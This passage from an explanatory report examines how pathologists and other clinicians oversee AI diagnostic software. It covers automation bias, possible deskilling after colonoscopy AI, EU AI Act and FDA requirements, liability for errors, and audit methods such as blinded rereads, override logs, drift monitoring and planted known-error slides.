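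The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In work closer to pathology, Evans and colleagues cite evidence of the effect among experts who screen for cervical cancer.

In Kunar's earlier experiments with software that marks suspicious areas, people found more rare cancers when the marks were right, but missed many more when the software marked the wrong place or nothing. The 2022 study tested when to show the marks. Participants read 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of them with cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 and left 20 unmarked. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. When the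 marks were optional, people looked at them in 34% of trials.

This lends some support to second reads, but the participants had no training in reading mammograms, and the cancers were copies of only four masses pasted into normal images. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of the image when they knew that marks would follow. The pathologist in Articulate Pro who left a doubtful focus for the software to flag may have done something similar.

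None of these experiments asked people to look for rare mistakes by software. Cancer is common in many pathology departments (it was present in 72% of the Nanfang biopsies), so the usual prevalence effect may be small there, but wrong output from a good model is rare everywhere. Reviewers probably check less carefully after the software has been right hundreds of times, though this is an inference from other tasks.

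A reviewer can also have a good reason to defer to the model. If the model is right in 98% of yes-or-no cases and the pathologist in 90%, and their errors are unrelated, the model will be right in about 84% of their disagreements. A pathologist who defers for this reason will let most of the model's errors through, unless a stain shows which answer is right.

### Whether skill fades

A reviewer who rarely makes a diagnosis without software may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists did without AI before and after their four Polish centres started using it to detect polyps in late 2021. The study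 ran from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

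Differences in patients' age and sex don't explain the fall in detection rates. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, but adjusting for both factors lowered the odds ratio from 0.73 to 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Other differences between the patients, or a heavier workload, might explain the fall. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so it can't show whether detection rates were falling anyway.

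Even if AI caused the fall, a change of habit seems more plausible than experienced doctors losing a skill within a few months. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less over the bowel wall when using AI. If doctors carried this habit into colonoscopies without AI, they would miss adenomas that they could still recognise if they looked at them, and the fall might be easy to reverse.

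van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and put the effort into other things. They consider this harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is missing or wrong. That is exactly what a reviewer needs, so the more hopeful term doesn't remove the problem for oversight.

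In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, reports a reassuring signal in that study. The evidence is therefore mixed even in colonoscopy.

The reply also raises a problem for studies that measure the benefit of AI. Suppose endoscopists found adenomas in 28% of patients before they started using AI, still find them in 28% with it, and now find them in only 22% when it is off. A trial that compares the last two figures would show a gain of six points from the software, although patients are no better off than before. A reader study could overstate the benefit in the same way if its pathologists already use AI every day.

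There is much less evidence for pathologists. Casu writes that researchers have documented AI-induced loss of skill in computational pathology, as well as in radiology and colonoscopy, but cites no pathology study that measured it. In the tumour-cell experiment he describes, each person read once without AI and once with it, so the experiment can't show how months of use affect unaided reading. The Centre for Personalised Medicine's *Impact of AI in diagnostics and pathology* (2026), a report on a roundtable discussion in Oxford, lists training among the participants' concerns, which is a reason to study the problem but not evidence of harm.

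Trainees may be at greater risk because they might never develop the skill. If a model handles the clear cases, a trainee sees fewer ordinary benign slides and has less chance to learn what normal variation looks like. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence for trainee endoscopists. They add that professional societies, including the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, are writing guidance on training with AI but have little evidence to base it on.

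Pathology is well suited to testing for a loss of skill because pathologists can read the same slides again years later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a department would need about 680 unaided readings of cancer slides before it introduced the software and 680 afterwards. Ten pathologists could do this by each reading 68 cancer slides, mixed with benign ones, in each period. Testing a similar department without the software would help to rule out other causes.

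### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

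These requirements deal well with authority but only partly with the ability to detect errors. They set no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and not for a cancer diagnosis.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The criticism seems fair, because a warning in the software can't reduce a pathologist's caseload. Awareness may not help much anyway, since a warning did little to help the clinicians reading chest radiographs.

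The duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The previous date was 2 August 2027. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, explains that diagnostic software counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most such products. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, so the duties could change again before 2028.

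In the United States, the FDA relied on the pathologist as a safeguard when it authorised Paige Prostate in 2021. It named false negatives and false positives as potential risks, but judged that they are reduced because the software plays a supporting role and a qualified pathologist considers the patient's history and can order further tests. The FDA also wrote in its summary that the final diagnosis shouldn't rest solely on the algorithm and that the device doesn't help with grading. Articulate Pro's pathologists saw proposed grades, which therefore go beyond the 2021 US authorisation.

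The eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* sets the rule for later products of this type. The label must describe the software as an adjunct, tell users to carry out their complete standard evaluation of the slide, and list situations in which the software may fail. The developer must also test users with and without the software. The rule doesn't specifically require developers to measure how often users reject wrong output, so a product could show a net gain even if pathologists accepted most of its mistakes.

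Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in January 2025, reverses the usual roles. The pathologist diagnoses the biopsy first, and the software then checks only the cases the pathologist called benign, so it can't lead a pathologist to withdraw a cancer diagnosis. If it flags a slide, a pathologist can change the diagnosis, reject the flag or seek more information.

Innolitics reports that Galen Second Read has a per-slide sensitivity of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 69.2% to 92.9%) and a specificity of 91.6% on cases initially diagnosed as benign. Suppose 10 of 1,000 slides that pathologists called benign contain cancer. The software would flag about eight of them, along with about 83 benign slides. Only 9% of its flags would be correct, so the pathologist would still have to pick out the missed cancers from many false alarms. In a reader study with 12 pathologists and 772 cases, sensitivity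 rose from 90.5% to 93.9% with the software, while specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%.

Genius Cervical AI, cervical screening software that the FDA authorised in January 2024, selects 30 objects from each slide and shows them in a gallery beside the whole image. A reviewer who looks only at the gallery will miss any abnormal cell that the software left out.

### Who answers for an error

Negligence law varies between countries, but liability generally depends on whether a doctor took reasonable care, not just on whether the diagnosis was wrong. A pathologist who accepts the software's wrong "benign" result without examining the slide would have a weak defence, particularly if the software's label requires a complete evaluation. The defence is stronger if the pathologist examined the slide properly and other competent pathologists would have made the same mistake. The developer may also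 bear some responsibility, for example if it knew that the software failed on that type of tissue and left this off the label.

A pathologist who wrongly overrules the software may look worse in hindsight, because the record shows a correct warning and a decision to reject it. In the Galen example, 83 of the 91 flags are false, so rejecting a flag is usually right. But a court would see only the case in which the rejection was wrong. Pathologists who worry about this have a reason to defer to the software even when their own judgement is sound.

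They could also protect themselves by ordering a stain for every flagged slide. At the €25 to €50 per stain assumed in the Utrecht trials, 91 stains would cost about €2,300 to €4,600, or roughly €280 to €570 per cancer found if the stains confirmed all eight. This might be good practice here, although defensive testing often wastes money.

The hospital also shares responsibility, since it chooses the software, sets the workload and decides whether anyone checks the results. If it gives a pathologist 30 seconds per case, it can't reasonably treat their signature as proof of a careful review. Holding the pathologist responsible for every error would also do little to prevent more errors, because it wouldn't change the conditions that allowed them.

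### Checks that don't depend on one reader

A hospital can check whether its reviewers catch errors by running a blinded audit, in which another pathologist rereads a random sample of cases without seeing the signed report or the software's output. A random sample can also reveal errors that both the first pathologist and the software made.

Audits need to be fairly large. If 80 of 10,000 signed reports are wrong, a random sample of 200 has about a 20% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 500 will contain four on average. But if the auditor is wrong in 2% of cases, the auditor will also make about ten mistakes in those 500 readings. The hospital therefore needs stains or a panel to determine who was right when the auditor disagrees with the original report.

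Override logs take less work because the software can record them automatically. Casu recommends tracking who overturned whom, and whether the human or the AI was right. Recording who was right is essential because reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in accuracy. In the earlier example, the reviewer overruled 218 outputs, 120 of them rightly. A reviewer who overruled 218 outputs at random would have the same override rate of 2.2%, but would be right in only about four cases.

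Drift monitoring looks for changes in the software's behaviour over time, for example after a laboratory replaces its scanner. The simplest version tracks the share of slides that the software flags, which requires no extra diagnoses but can miss serious problems. The hypothetical model from the first section flagged 448 of 1,000 biopsies and missed 12 of 400 cancers. If a new scanner reduced the model's sensitivity from 97% to 90%, the model would miss 40 cancers and flag 420 biopsies. Chance alone can move the flag rate by about three percentage points in a sample of 1,000, so a drop from 44.8% to 42.0% wouldn't stand out. It would be more sensitive to rescan a set of slides with known diagnoses after every change and run them through the software.

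Evans and colleagues suggest that their method could become a routine hospital audit, which would measure reviewers directly. A pathology department could plant archived slides that the software is known to get wrong and count how often pathologists catch the mistake. If they caught 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%. Spread over 10,000 cases, those 50 slides would raise the share of wrong outputs only from 2% to about 2.5%, so pathologists would be unlikely to become more alert.

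The department would need its pathologists' consent and a reliable way to keep the planted cases out of real patients' records. In the mammography study, the computer revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. Pathologists may want a stain before they report, so the department would need to have stained slides ready or reveal at that point that the case was planted. Evans and colleagues also mention laboratory work in which a short run of images with many targets changed how people later searched for rare targets. A department could try this by starting a session with several known software errors, then use planted cases to see whether its pathologists catch more of the real errors.
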